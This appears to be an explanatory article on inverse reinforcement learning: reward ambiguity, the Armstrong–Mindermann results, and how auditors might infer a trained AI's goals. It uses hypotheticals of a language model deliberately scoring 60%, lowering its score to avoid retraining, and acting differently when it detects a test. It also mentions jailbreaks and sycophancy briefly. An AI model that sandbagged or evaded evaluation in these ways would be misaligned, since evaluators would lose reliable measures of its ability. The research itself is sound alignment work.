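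Scaling is missing from the first two rows because an observer can infer the size of a noisy agent's reward from how often it makes mistakes. With $\beta = 20$, the corridor agent steps right 86% of the time in cell 4. If the door were worth twice as much, it would do so 98% of the time. An observer who didn't know $\beta$ couldn't infer the scale, but would lose no other information about the reward.

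Perfect optimality leaves much more open. A reward $R_2$ has the same optimal actions as $R_1$ if there is some function $\psi$ of the state for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau(s,a)}\left[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\right] \le \psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when action $a$ is optimal under $R_1$. The function $\psi$ gives each state a new value, which can be any number. Optimal actions must achieve that value, and all other actions must fall short of it, but they can fall short by any amount.

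A perfect agent's behaviour therefore doesn't show which rejected option is second best. For example, if it chooses among three places worth 2, 1 and 0, it always goes to the first. A Boltzmann agent with $\beta = 1$ would go to them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, so its choices reveal the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that this limitation of perfect agents affects every environment except those with one state and two actions. A worse agent can thus be easier to interpret, but only if its mistakes follow the formula the observer assumes.

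The observer can rule out the constant reward only if all tied actions are visible. When every action earns zero reward, all actions are tied, and an agent that sometimes chose each of them would be easy to tell apart from one rewarded for reaching the door. But an agent with zero reward could also break every tie by stepping right, and then the observer couldn't tell the difference. If tie-breaking can hide optimal actions in this way, the observer can't recover even the full set of optimal policies.

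An observer usually sees runs instead of a complete policy. Skalse and colleagues show that this makes little difference for Boltzmann or maximum-causal-entropy agents. These agents take every action occasionally, so enough runs will reveal their policy in every state they can reach.

An optimal agent visits only the states on its best paths. Suppose the corridor agent always starts in cell 3, and entering cell 1 also ends the episode. The agent walks right whether cell 1 is worth 0 or 0.95, because the door is equally close and worth 1. If it started in cell 2, a reward of 0.95 for cell 1 would make it turn left, since the door is three steps away and worth only 0.81 from there. The observer never sees the agent in cell 2, so the runs fit both rewards.

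### When the environment changes

Ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the behaviour would lead to the same result. For example, an engineer who wants to train a copy of a Boltzmann or maximum-causal-entropy agent for the same environment can use any reward that fits, because its STARC distance from the true reward is zero. If the agent is perfectly optimal, any reward with the same optimal actions is enough.

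An auditor often wants to know what the agent would do somewhere else. Whether the ambiguity is harmless then depends on what changes.

| Difference between two rewards | Same environment | New transition function | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Same ranking of policies | Same ranking | Same ranking |
| Shaping | Same ranking of policies | Same ranking | Ranking can change |
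| Redistribution | Same ranking of policies | Ranking can change | Same ranking |

Shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal under a new transition function, because it shifts the return of every path from a given start by the same amount, whether or not the path was possible before. The shaped rewards for A and B may mislead a person reading them, but a planner using them would still make the right choices if the routes changed.

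Those shaped rewards can lead to different behaviour if the discount factor changes. Suppose a researcher trains a new agent on them with a discount factor of 0.88 instead of 0.9. Staying at B forever now loses only 8.3 in total discounted reward, while leaving still loses 9. The new agent therefore goes to B and stays there, even though B was never the original agent's goal. An agent trained on the original rewards would still leave.

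This can happen by accident, since researchers often choose discount factors somewhat arbitrarily. An even smaller change in the discount factor would have the same effect if the potential were larger. Skalse and Abate prove that for any difference in discount factor, some reward functions that fit the original behaviour equally well rank policies in almost opposite orders. The only exception is an environment where the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

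They prove the same for changes to the transition function. Skalse and colleagues had already shown why the problem is so severe. Let $\tau_1$ be the original transition function and $\tau_2$ the new one, and let $L(s,a)$ be any numbers at all. There is always a reward $R_2$ that fits the original behaviour and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tau_2(s,a)}\left[R_2(s,a,s')\right] = L(s,a) \quad\text{wherever}\quad \tau_1(s,a) \neq \tau_2(s,a)$$

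Wherever the results of an action have changed, the original behaviour puts no limit on that action's expected reward. Skalse and Abate compare rewards using a STARC distance that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. For any observed policy, some pairs of rewards that fit it have a distance of 1, or arbitrarily close to 1, in the new environment, even if the change is tiny and affects only one state.

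A tiny change in probability can change which action the agent chooses. Suppose G is worth 101 and H is worth −99. If the two are equally likely, the action is still worth 1 on average, so the agent takes it instead of the safe option worth 0.5. If the chance of G falls from 50% to 49%, the average drops to −1 and the agent switches to the safe option. An agent with rewards of 1 for both G and H wouldn't switch. If the two rewards were further apart but still averaged 1, a smaller change in probability would be enough to make the agent switch.

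Skalse and Abate use a slippery grid to show how two agents that behave identically in one environment can do the opposite of each other in another. An agent that tries to move right is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work similarly. One reward function gives 1 for each of the three squares on the right. Another could give −1 for the square directly to the right and 2 for each of the diagonal ones, which also averages 1. If the rewards for moving left are the exact opposite, agents trained on the two reward functions behave identically on the slippery grid. If the floor stops being slippery, the first agent goes right and the second goes left.

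These worst-case results rule out a guarantee that a recovered reward will work in a new environment, but they don't show that it will usually fail. Skalse and Abate suggest that it might work with high probability if the true reward is likely to be simple and the algorithm looks for simple rewards. Someone relying on this would need a reason to expect the agent's reward to be simple. Observing the agent in several environments can also rule out some candidate rewards.

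Restricting the possible rewards can also help, provided the true reward meets the restriction. For example, state-only AIRL succeeded in small random environments where the true reward depended only on the state.

Even a strict assumption may remove only some of the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate consider reward functions that give reward for just one transition, and point out that no two of these differ by shaping. Assuming that the agent has such a reward function would rule out the misleading shaped rewards in the example with A and B, but it wouldn't settle the case of G and H. A reward of 2 for G alone and a reward of 2 for H alone both fit the assumption, and both make the action worth 1 on average. The observer would know that the agent's reward was for exactly one of the two outcomes, but not which one.

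## Can an agent's goal and its rationality be inferred together?

Even an observer who knows the planner can't tell apart rewards that differ by shaping or redistribution, and usually the observer doesn't know the planner either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's planner from its reward. An observer therefore can't recover both from behaviour by attributing the agent's mistakes to its limitations and its successes to its goal. They also argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They wrote about people, but most of their results apply to any agent.

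### Splitting a policy in two

Armstrong and Mindermann treat the planner as a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. A planner and a reward fit an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer, or in more environments, adds nothing. Even so, every reward fits every policy. The proof takes two lines:

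1. Choose any reward $R$ and any policy $\pi$, and let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward.
2. Then $p(R) = \pi$.

An observer who knows the planner can rule out some rewards, but one who allows every planner can't rule out any.

Probabilities don't help unless some planners are more likely than others. Suppose an agent wants either to reach a door or to avoid it, and either walks to the door or stays away. There are four possible planners.

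| Planner | If the agent wants the door | If the agent wants to avoid the door |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Walks to the door | Stays away |
| Contrary | Stays away | Walks to the door |
| Always walks | Walks to the door | Walks to the door |
| Always stays | Stays away | Stays away |

The agent walks to the door. Two of the four planners produce this behaviour if it wants the door, and two produce it if it wants to avoid the door. If all four planners are equally likely, the observer's odds between the two goals don't change. In general, the probability of a policy given a reward is

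$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

If every possible planner is equally likely, this probability is the same for every reward, so the observer's beliefs about the reward don't change. Any conclusion about the agent's goal has to come from $P(p)$, the observer's prior assumptions about planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

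### A score of 60%

Suppose a language model takes a test of 100 true-or-false questions and gets 60 right. At least three explanations fit.

| What the model wants | How it chooses its answers | Score if it made no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| To pass, with a point for each right answer | It picks the answer it believes is right, but is mistaken on 40 questions | 100% |
| To score exactly 60% | It knows every answer and gets 40 wrong on purpose | 60% |
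| To fail, with a point for each wrong answer | It picks the answer it believes is wrong, but is mistaken on 60 questions | 0% |

An evaluator would care whether a model scores 60% because it lacks skill or because it aims for 60%. A model that lacks skill can't do better for now, whereas one that aims for 60% could score 100% as soon as its incentives changed.

More questions wouldn't settle the matter, because all three explanations can be extended to cover any further answers. Suppose the evaluator tells the model that its developers will retrain it if it scores above 50%, and its score on the next test drops to 45%. The drop would fit a capable model protecting itself, but a model that wants to pass might also answer worse under threat, and a model that wants to fail might concentrate better. The new score rules out some specific explanations, such as a wish to pass combined with a constant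 level of skill, but it doesn't rule out the wish to pass.

The evaluator could also ask the model whether it tried its best, but the reply is another output of the same policy. A model that aims to pass and one that aims to score 60% could both say yes.

The split between planner and reward matters because the three explanations predict the same answers but, as the last column of the table shows, different outcomes if the model became more capable and its goal stayed the same. The scores of a more capable version would help distinguish the explanations, but only if the evaluator could tell that the upgrade had improved the planner without changing the reward.

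### The cost of acting on the wrong reward

Someone might use a recovered reward to train a new agent, or to act on the original agent's behalf. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a limit on how well anyone can do this without knowing how the evidence relates to the true reward. They studied agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's sensor and gives the robot the maximum reward. If any error is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to IRL by treating the observed behaviour as the unreliable signal.

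The regret of a policy is the return it loses compared with the best policy:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V_R^{*} - V_R^{\pi}$$

The theorem states that for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{R}\, \text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R}\, \text{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

For every policy, there is a possible reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

The proof pairs each reward with its negative. Let $R$ be the reward with the widest gap between the best possible return, $M$, and the worst, $m$. This gap, $M - m$, is the largest possible regret. If a policy has a return of $V$ under $R$, its regret is $M - V$. Under $-R$, every return changes sign, so the best possible return is $-m$ and the policy's regret is $V - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one must be at least half the largest possible regret.

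*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result and illustrates it with an example in which only one of two states is truly rewarded, but nobody knows which. Always staying in the same state could earn no reward. Alternating between the two earns half of the available reward whichever state is the rewarded one, and no policy can guarantee more.

This bound describes the worst case and doesn't predict how well a typical guess would do. It also holds only if both $R$ and $-R$ remain possible, so an assumption that rules out one of them can remove the problem. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising for this reason, and see it as a reason to state exactly how the evidence relates to the true reward.

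### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

In other areas of machine learning, researchers get around results like this by preferring simple explanations. A planner that has 60 arbitrary facts and lacks 40 others seems more natural than one that aims to fail but usually can't. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. The observer would then choose the planner and reward with the shortest joint description.

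They show that three absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, have very short descriptions. The table applies each pair to the model that took the test.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero for everything | It wants nothing and simply gives these answers |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | It wants to give exactly these answers and never makes a mistake |
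| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action $\pi$ takes, 0 for any other | It wants to avoid exactly these answers and fails every time |

The greedy pair uses the same reward that would make a bottle cap's behaviour look rational. For a language model that samples its tokens, the equivalent pair is a reward equal to each token's log probability and a planner that chooses tokens in proportion to the exponential of their immediate reward.

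These pairs are short because a program can build them from any other pair that fits. To build the indifferent pair, the program applies $p$ to $R$, which gives $\pi$. It then adds an instruction to return $\pi$ for every reward, and sets the reward to zero. If the extra instructions take at most $c$ bits, then

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest description and $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner. This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest. If the simplest pair took a million bits and the extra instructions took 100, the indifferent pair would take at most 1,000,100. The greedy pair needs a few different instructions, which compare each action with the one $\pi$ takes. The anti-greedy pair adds two minus signs.

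Those minus signs also work on a sensible pair. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

A chess player who fits the description "wants to win and plays well" also fits "wants to lose and always does the opposite of what would achieve that". The second description is barely longer than the first, so preferring the simpler description does little to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

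Both results are theorems, but they depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore define a language as reasonable if the operations above add at most $c$ bits, for a $c$ that seems small enough. They point out that ordinary languages can express these operations briefly. For example, finding the action with the highest reward takes a short loop.

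They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time seems to penalise the greedy pair, which has to compute $\pi$ again for each action it compares. But a planner that can read the reward's code could recognise its form and compute $\pi$ only once. The indifferent pair is about as fast as $\pi$. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. An observer could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but a pair could meet this requirement by using an indifferent planner in half of the states and a greedy one in the other half.

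Machine learning usually enforces simplicity differently, by penalising large or numerous parameters. Rohin Shah, who introduced Armstrong's informal version of the argument, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, notes that the proof doesn't clearly extend to such penalties, but he still takes it as a sign that they wouldn't be enough.

### Is the sensible pair really more complicated?

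The theorems show that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but they don't show that the sensible pair is more complex. The sensible pair is the one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they are irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is more complex than the degenerate pairs, and they give three arguments.

Human biases are intricate. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is in every situation and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

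Judgements of rationality also depend on who makes them. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. In another, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A sensible pairing of goal and rationality would therefore contain information about the judge as well as the person judged, and the policy doesn't contain this information.

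The third argument is that people have tried to explain human rationality for thousands of years, and nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour.

These arguments support the claim that the sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the simplest pair that fits. If people's actions come from something like a planner working on a reward, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain both the planner and the reward. The degenerate pairs would then have to include that program plus some extra instructions, and so would be slightly longer than the sensible pair.

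A slight difference in length could be decisive, because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit. An extra 100 bits would make it about $10^{30}$ times less likely, so an explanation within $c$ bits of the simplest can still be far less probable. If the sensible pair were the shortest, a simplicity prior could strongly favor it over the degenerate ones. The opposite goal would be harder to dismiss, since a minus sign may add only a few bits.

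The information argument has a similar gap. Every way of splitting a policy contains information that the policy lacks, because it specifies where the split is. But including this information might not require a longer program if the split is already visible in the shortest program for the policy.

The degenerate pairs also have a counterpart in physics. A physicist could describe the universe as starting from nothing and following a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. The shortest version of that list would be about as short as the best real theory, yet physicists still expect simplicity to guide them to real laws. Physicists can often settle for correct predictions, but an observer who wants to know an agent's goal can't, because all pairs that fit a policy make the same predictions about it.

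### From people to trained networks

The proofs never use the fact that the agent is human. The conjecture does.

| Claim | Status | For a trained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any reward fits any policy under some planner | Proved | Applies unchanged |
| Every policy risks at least half the maximum regret | Proved, if every reward remains possible | Applies unchanged |
| The degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the simplest | Proved, for a reasonable language | Applies unchanged |
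| Reversing both planner and reward adds at most $c$ bits | Proved, for a reasonable language | Applies unchanged |
| The sensible pair is well above the simplest | Conjectured, from evidence about people | Needs a new argument |

The conjecture is probably false for some AI systems. For example, a chess program might look three moves ahead and pick the move that leaves it with the most valuable pieces. Its code contains a search procedure and a scoring rule, and is far shorter than a table of all its moves would be. Unless some trick produces the same moves with less code, a goal of having valuable pieces, paired with a three-move search, is about as short as any explanation of the program's moves can be.

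Even here, choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle whether the agent wants valuable pieces or wants checkmate and uses the value of its pieces as a rule of thumb. Both explanations lead to the same moves and could use nearly the same code, but the second puts the scoring rule in the planner instead of the reward. Losing a game with more pieces left on the board would be a failure only if the agent wants checkmate.

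A trained network has no such labelled parts, and its shortest description may not divide into a planner and a reward. If it doesn't, any division would add bits to the description, as the conjecture requires, but the observer might also have invented that division.

A network might want nothing and just behave the way it does, though everyone agrees that this explanation is wrong for a person. The indifferent planner paired with zero reward is a good description of the corridor network that always steps right and represents no outcome. An observer who ruled out this pair in advance would be assuming that the network has a goal.

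The standard for a correct decomposition may also differ between humans and AIs. Armstrong and Mindermann use human judgement, which varies across cultures. For an AI, the correct answer might be a fact about its computation, such as which outcome it represents and steers towards, and disagreement between judges wouldn't make that fact more complicated. The long history of failed attempts to explain human rationality isn't much evidence that the correct decomposition of an AI is complicated, since trained networks are recent and researchers can examine them in ways they can't examine people.

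But some of the difficulty would return if auditors had to decide which of a network's habits count as mistakes. If a language model agrees with users who are wrong, auditors could infer a reward for users' approval, or a reward for accuracy and a planner that gives users' opinions too much weight.

### Assumptions that would narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann think it may still be possible to infer preferences. People regularly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to these judgments too, so people must share some assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, which can concern the reward, the planner or both. They hope that a small number would be enough to infer the rest from data.

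In the test example, the evaluator can rule out one goal by assuming that a model does at least as well at its goal as random guessing would. Guessing would get about 50 of the 100 questions wrong, so a model whose goal was to fail would get at least about that many wrong. This model got only 40 wrong, so its goal isn't to fail. If the evaluator also assumes that threats don't affect skill, the drop to 45% is evidence against the goal being simply to pass. Either assumption could be false. For example, a model with systematically mistaken beliefs can do worse than chance at its goal.

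IRL algorithms already contain assumptions of this kind. The Boltzmann formula, for instance, assumes that $\beta$ is positive. Without that assumption, a model that gives the right answer 60% of the time fits equally well with a reward of 1 for right answers and $\beta = 0.41$, or a reward of 1 for wrong answers and $\beta = -0.41$.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) uses a more detailed planner, which plans a little, acts, then plans again. With this planner, the method can infer an agent's goal even from failed attempts, if the agent fails for the reasons in the model.

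Skalse and Abate expect any behavioural model to differ somewhat from the real planner, except possibly in very narrow domains. They cite experiments in which a wrong model caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. An inexact model may therefore still be useful.

It is less clear how many assumptions an observer needs. In the discussion of his post, Armstrong responds to readers who think a few obvious constraints would be enough. He agrees that each constraint rules out many rewards, but argues that an enormous number would remain. He says that by the time the constraints had singled out the right reward, people would in effect have written it by hand.

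*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for telling preferences from biases. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of each, and an algorithm learns the difference well enough to use everything else people have written. Without the labels, the algorithm would treat a psychology paper as just more human behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are so entangled that the algorithm goes wrong as soon as it moves beyond the labelled examples. Anchoring, for example, looks much like an ordinary taste. A more intelligent algorithm wouldn't help, because the categories would be unclear.

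The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had identified the same obstacle in 2015. He described an "easy goal inference problem," in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version far from solved.

Christiano was thinking of AI systems that serve people's goals better than people can themselves. A perfect prediction of someone's behaviour only allows a system to copy them, mistakes included. To do better, it needs a model of which actions are mistakes, and greater predictive accuracy doesn't supply one. Christiano thought that simple models of error would work for tasks such as driving somewhere, but probably not for designing a city. He also suspected that the most principled answer to what the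 human brain optimises would be something like reproductive success, which isn't the answer anyone wants. The equivalent answer for a trained network would be its training reward, which may not be its internal goal.

Christiano's argument applies only in part to an auditor, who isn't trying to outperform the AI. An auditor who wants to predict what this system will do next doesn't need to separate its mistakes from its goals. Separating them matters for predicting how a more capable successor will behave, or for deciding whether a low test score reflects a lack of ability.

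Another response is to keep the preference for simplicity but also favour planners that would do well under many different rewards, on the grounds that evolution or training tends to produce competent agents. This counts against the indifferent planner, which does the same thing whatever the reward. Taken too far, though, it treats every mistake as a preference, so the model that scored 60% would be interpreted as a perfect planner whose reward favoured its 40 wrong answers.

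Other proposals use the agent's internal processes. June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* selects a decision algorithm that matches the causal processes in a person's brain and also gives the shortest summary of the person's behaviour. Requiring a match with the brain could exclude pairs of goal and rationality that reproduce the behaviour through different internal processes. The proposal assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the brain. It also assumes that the selected algorithm contains the person's real values.

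Armstrong and Mindermann give a simpler example of the same idea. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. Her call is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want to win money and think that her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he will win.

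Inspecting Alice's algorithm could settle the question. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But this works only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. In a brain or a trained network, nobody has labelled the variables, so the observer has to work out what they represent.

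Even a complete and correctly labelled algorithm sometimes doesn't determine the agent's goal. In his post on assigning values, Armstrong describes a machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button. Pressing the switch again reverses the change. That is the whole algorithm, apart from a timer that eventually turns the machine off. The machine may want to press the first button and be forced by the switch to press the second, or it may want to press the second and be freed by the switch to do so. Its preference may also change each time the switch is pressed, so that it always does what it wants.

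Language models can present the same puzzle. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do things its developers trained it to refuse. The prompt might override the model's goal, release a goal that training had suppressed, or give the model a new goal for the rest of the conversation. Armstrong's machine is too simple to contain evidence favouring one of these readings. A large network might contain such evidence, for example a representation of the original goal that stays active while the model acts against it. An auditor who found one would still have to assume that it is the model's goal and not just information about what its developers want.

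## Does access to the AI and its training remove the ambiguity?

Unlike someone studying a person, an auditor with full access to an AI system can restart it from any state, run it in purpose-built environments, read the exact probability of every action, look up how its developers trained it, and inspect its weights. Each kind of access removes a different part of the ambiguity.

### Resets and exact probabilities

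Restarting an agent in states it wouldn't normally reach shows what it would do there. For example, an optimal agent that always starts in cell 3 of the corridor may never reveal that it also values cell 1. An auditor who puts the agent in cell 2 can see whether it turns left. Resets also keep the trials independent, since a restored copy of a network doesn't remember the previous trial.

Exact probabilities help when the agent is noisy. An outside observer has to estimate the policy by counting actions, which works badly for rare ones. Suppose two actions have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million. Under maximum causal entropy, their values differ by $\alpha \ln 1000$, or about $6.9\alpha$, but an observer of 500 choices will probably see neither action. An auditor can read both probabilities from the network's output. They may still be uninformative, because training does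 little to make the ratio between two very rare actions accurate.

Even a perfect record of the policy doesn't determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count what is missing for a maximum-causal-entropy agent whose reward depends on the state and the action. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30, because the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. The 10 missing numbers are the values of the states, $v(s)$. For any choice of $v$, exactly one reward fits the policy:

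$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Changing $v$ has the same effect as shaping the reward.

### Designed environments

An action can have a high value because it is rewarding in itself or because it leads to reward later. A second environment in which the action leads somewhere else can help an auditor separate the two, because it changes only the value that comes from later reward.

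Cao and colleagues give the exact condition. Take two environments with the same states and actions, but with different transition functions $\tau$ and $\tilde\tau$ or different discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde\tau(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

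can hold for every state and action only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is the same in all states. The agent's policies in the two environments then determine its reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if someone could shape the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second, and end up with the same function.

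A small change to the environment isn't enough. Suppose the second environment is a copy of the first, except that one action leads to cell X instead of cell Y. Any potential that gives X and Y the same value shapes the reward identically in both environments, so the change supplies at most one of the 10 missing numbers. Cao and colleagues warn that even when the condition holds, the equations may be so close to failing it that small errors in the measured policy cause large errors in the reward. Exact probabilities are valuable because they avoid those measurement errors.

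*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three agents in different environments, and to two agents that differ only in their discount factors. A trained AI's discount factor is harder to change than the walls of a maze, because a network usually has no setting for it. Retraining with a different discount factor produces a new network that may have a different goal.

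Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier considered a perfectly optimal agent, which makes no mistakes for an observer to learn from. Most IRL until then had used one fixed environment, as *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes. Amin and Singh let the observer choose any transition function, and assumed that the reward depends only on the state. Their procedure has three steps:

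1. Group the states into pairs and let the agent choose, in each pair, which state to stay in forever. Keep the winners and repeat until one state is left, which is the best.
2. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $p$ and otherwise to the best. Adjust $p$ until the agent is about to switch.

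If the agent switches at $p = 0.3$, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. One environment can test all the states at once. With 1,000 states, the first two steps take about 10 environments each, and seven more environments determine every value to within 0.01. The scale and the zero point remain arbitrary, but they don't affect behaviour in any environment.

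Few experimenters can rewire an environment this freely, so Amin and Singh also tested a version in which they could only place walls in a 10×10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts got some square's reward wrong by more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many remaining rewards as possible, the largest error averaged 0.27. With 25 random mazes, the largest error was 0.97 at best.

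Testing an agent in more mazes can never rule out a reward of zero everywhere, so Amin and Singh guarantee a correct answer only for agents that have a preference.

Both methods also need a known planner and a goal that stays the same across environments. The second requirement may fail for a language model that recognises an artificial environment as a test and behaves differently there. Cao and colleagues' equations can partly check for this. With 10 states and 4 actions, two environments give 40 equations for 20 unknown state values, so it may be that no reward fits both policies. In that case, either the goal changed or the behavioural model was wrong, but the equations can't show which.

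The check can also raise a false alarm, because Cao and colleagues assume that an action's reward is the same in both environments. The earlier agent gets 2 for G and 0 for H. If the auditor makes its action always lead to H, the action's expected reward falls from 1 to 0, although the agent's goal hasn't changed. Amin and Singh avoid this problem by attaching rewards to states.

Language models fit the framework less well than maze agents do. Nobody can redesign the step that adds a token to the text, and two different prompts have no states in common. An auditor can vary what a tool or a user sends back, but then has to decide which situations count as the same state in different environments. "The agent has deleted the file" might be one state, or many if the agent's objective depends on who owned the file.

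### How exact must the behavioural model be?

The training algorithm suggests a behavioural model. A language model perfectly tuned with RLHF would follow the formula behind the log ratio. An agent that always takes the action its network rates highest is closer to perfect optimality. But training only approximates these ideals, so an auditor needs to know how much deviation from them IRL can tolerate.

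Skalse and Abate answer this for the three standard models. A model tolerates an error if the observer is still certain to recover a reward equivalent to the true one. The table uses two standards of equivalence and applies to an observer who knows the discount factor and the transition function.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the ranking of all policies | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
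|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Only a wrong $\beta$ | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and its most likely actions are exactly the optimal ones |
| Maximum causal entropy | Only a wrong $\alpha$ | Some others, with no simple description |
| Perfect optimality | None | None |

The Boltzmann model tolerates wrong assumptions best. An auditor who only wants to know how the agent would act without mistakes doesn't need the right formula for them, as long as the agent makes each one less often than it acts correctly. A maximum-causal-entropy agent can violate this condition. Like the traveller who takes the direct train, it may prefer an action that would be second best for an agent that never made mistakes.

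Mistakes about the discount factor or the environment are more serious. Suppose an agent can take a silver coin beside it, enter a one-way passage to a gold coin, or leave with nothing. Reaching the gold coin takes three steps longer than reaching the silver one, and each choice ends the episode. Silver is worth 1 to the agent, gold is worth 1.2, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 3$. The delay cuts the gold coin's value to $1.2 \times 0.9^3 = 0.875$, so the agent takes silver 58% of the time and gold 40%.

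An observer sees these probabilities and calculates what each coin is worth. The auditor then puts both coins beside the agent, and the observer uses the recovered reward to predict how often the agent will take gold.

| Observer's assumptions | Silver | Gold | Predicted choice of gold with both coins nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 1.2 | 63% |
| $\beta$ is 1.5 instead of 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 63% |
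| $\gamma$ is 0.99 instead of 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 41% |
| The delay is one step instead of three | 1 | 0.97 | 47% |

The wrong $\beta$ doubles both rewards, which is harmless. The other two errors reverse the order of the coins, because the observer mistakes the agent's impatience, or the length of the passage, for a preference for silver. The auditor could expose the error here by running the second layout. The agent would take gold 63% of the time, and the observer could work out the correct discount factor by comparing the two layouts.

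*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor or transition function does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate had earlier presumed that it would. They measured the error with a STARC distance, on a scale where 1 means opposite rewards, and proved that no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed, however small the mistake. Recovered rewards transfer badly to new environments for the same reason.

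These are worst cases, and knowing more about the reward can rule them out. For instance, if the agent can be rewarded for only one transition, a wrong discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. With only one valuable coin, the agent's best plan would be to fetch it, however heavily it discounted future rewards.

Developers normally have a record of the discount factor they used in training, which is an advantage over studying people. But a trained network doesn't necessarily act on it. Training rewards behaviour that does well at that discount factor in the training environments, and the same behaviour might also do well at many other discount factors. If the agent never had to choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later, training didn't push it toward any particular degree of patience.

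A planner can also differ slightly from the model in ways that don't involve these parameters. Skalse and Abate show that for any behavioural model in which policies change continuously with the reward, an arbitrarily small change in the policy can turn the inferred reward into nearly its opposite. This happens when the agent has only a weak preference. With two actions and $\beta = 1$, a reward of 0.01 for the first makes the agent choose it 50.25% of the time, and a reward of −0.01 makes it 49.75%, so a change of half a percentage point is enough to reverse the inferred preference. They accept that such weak rewards are unlikely and suggest excluding them. The result matters less for an agent with strong preferences.

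### Experiments with wrong models

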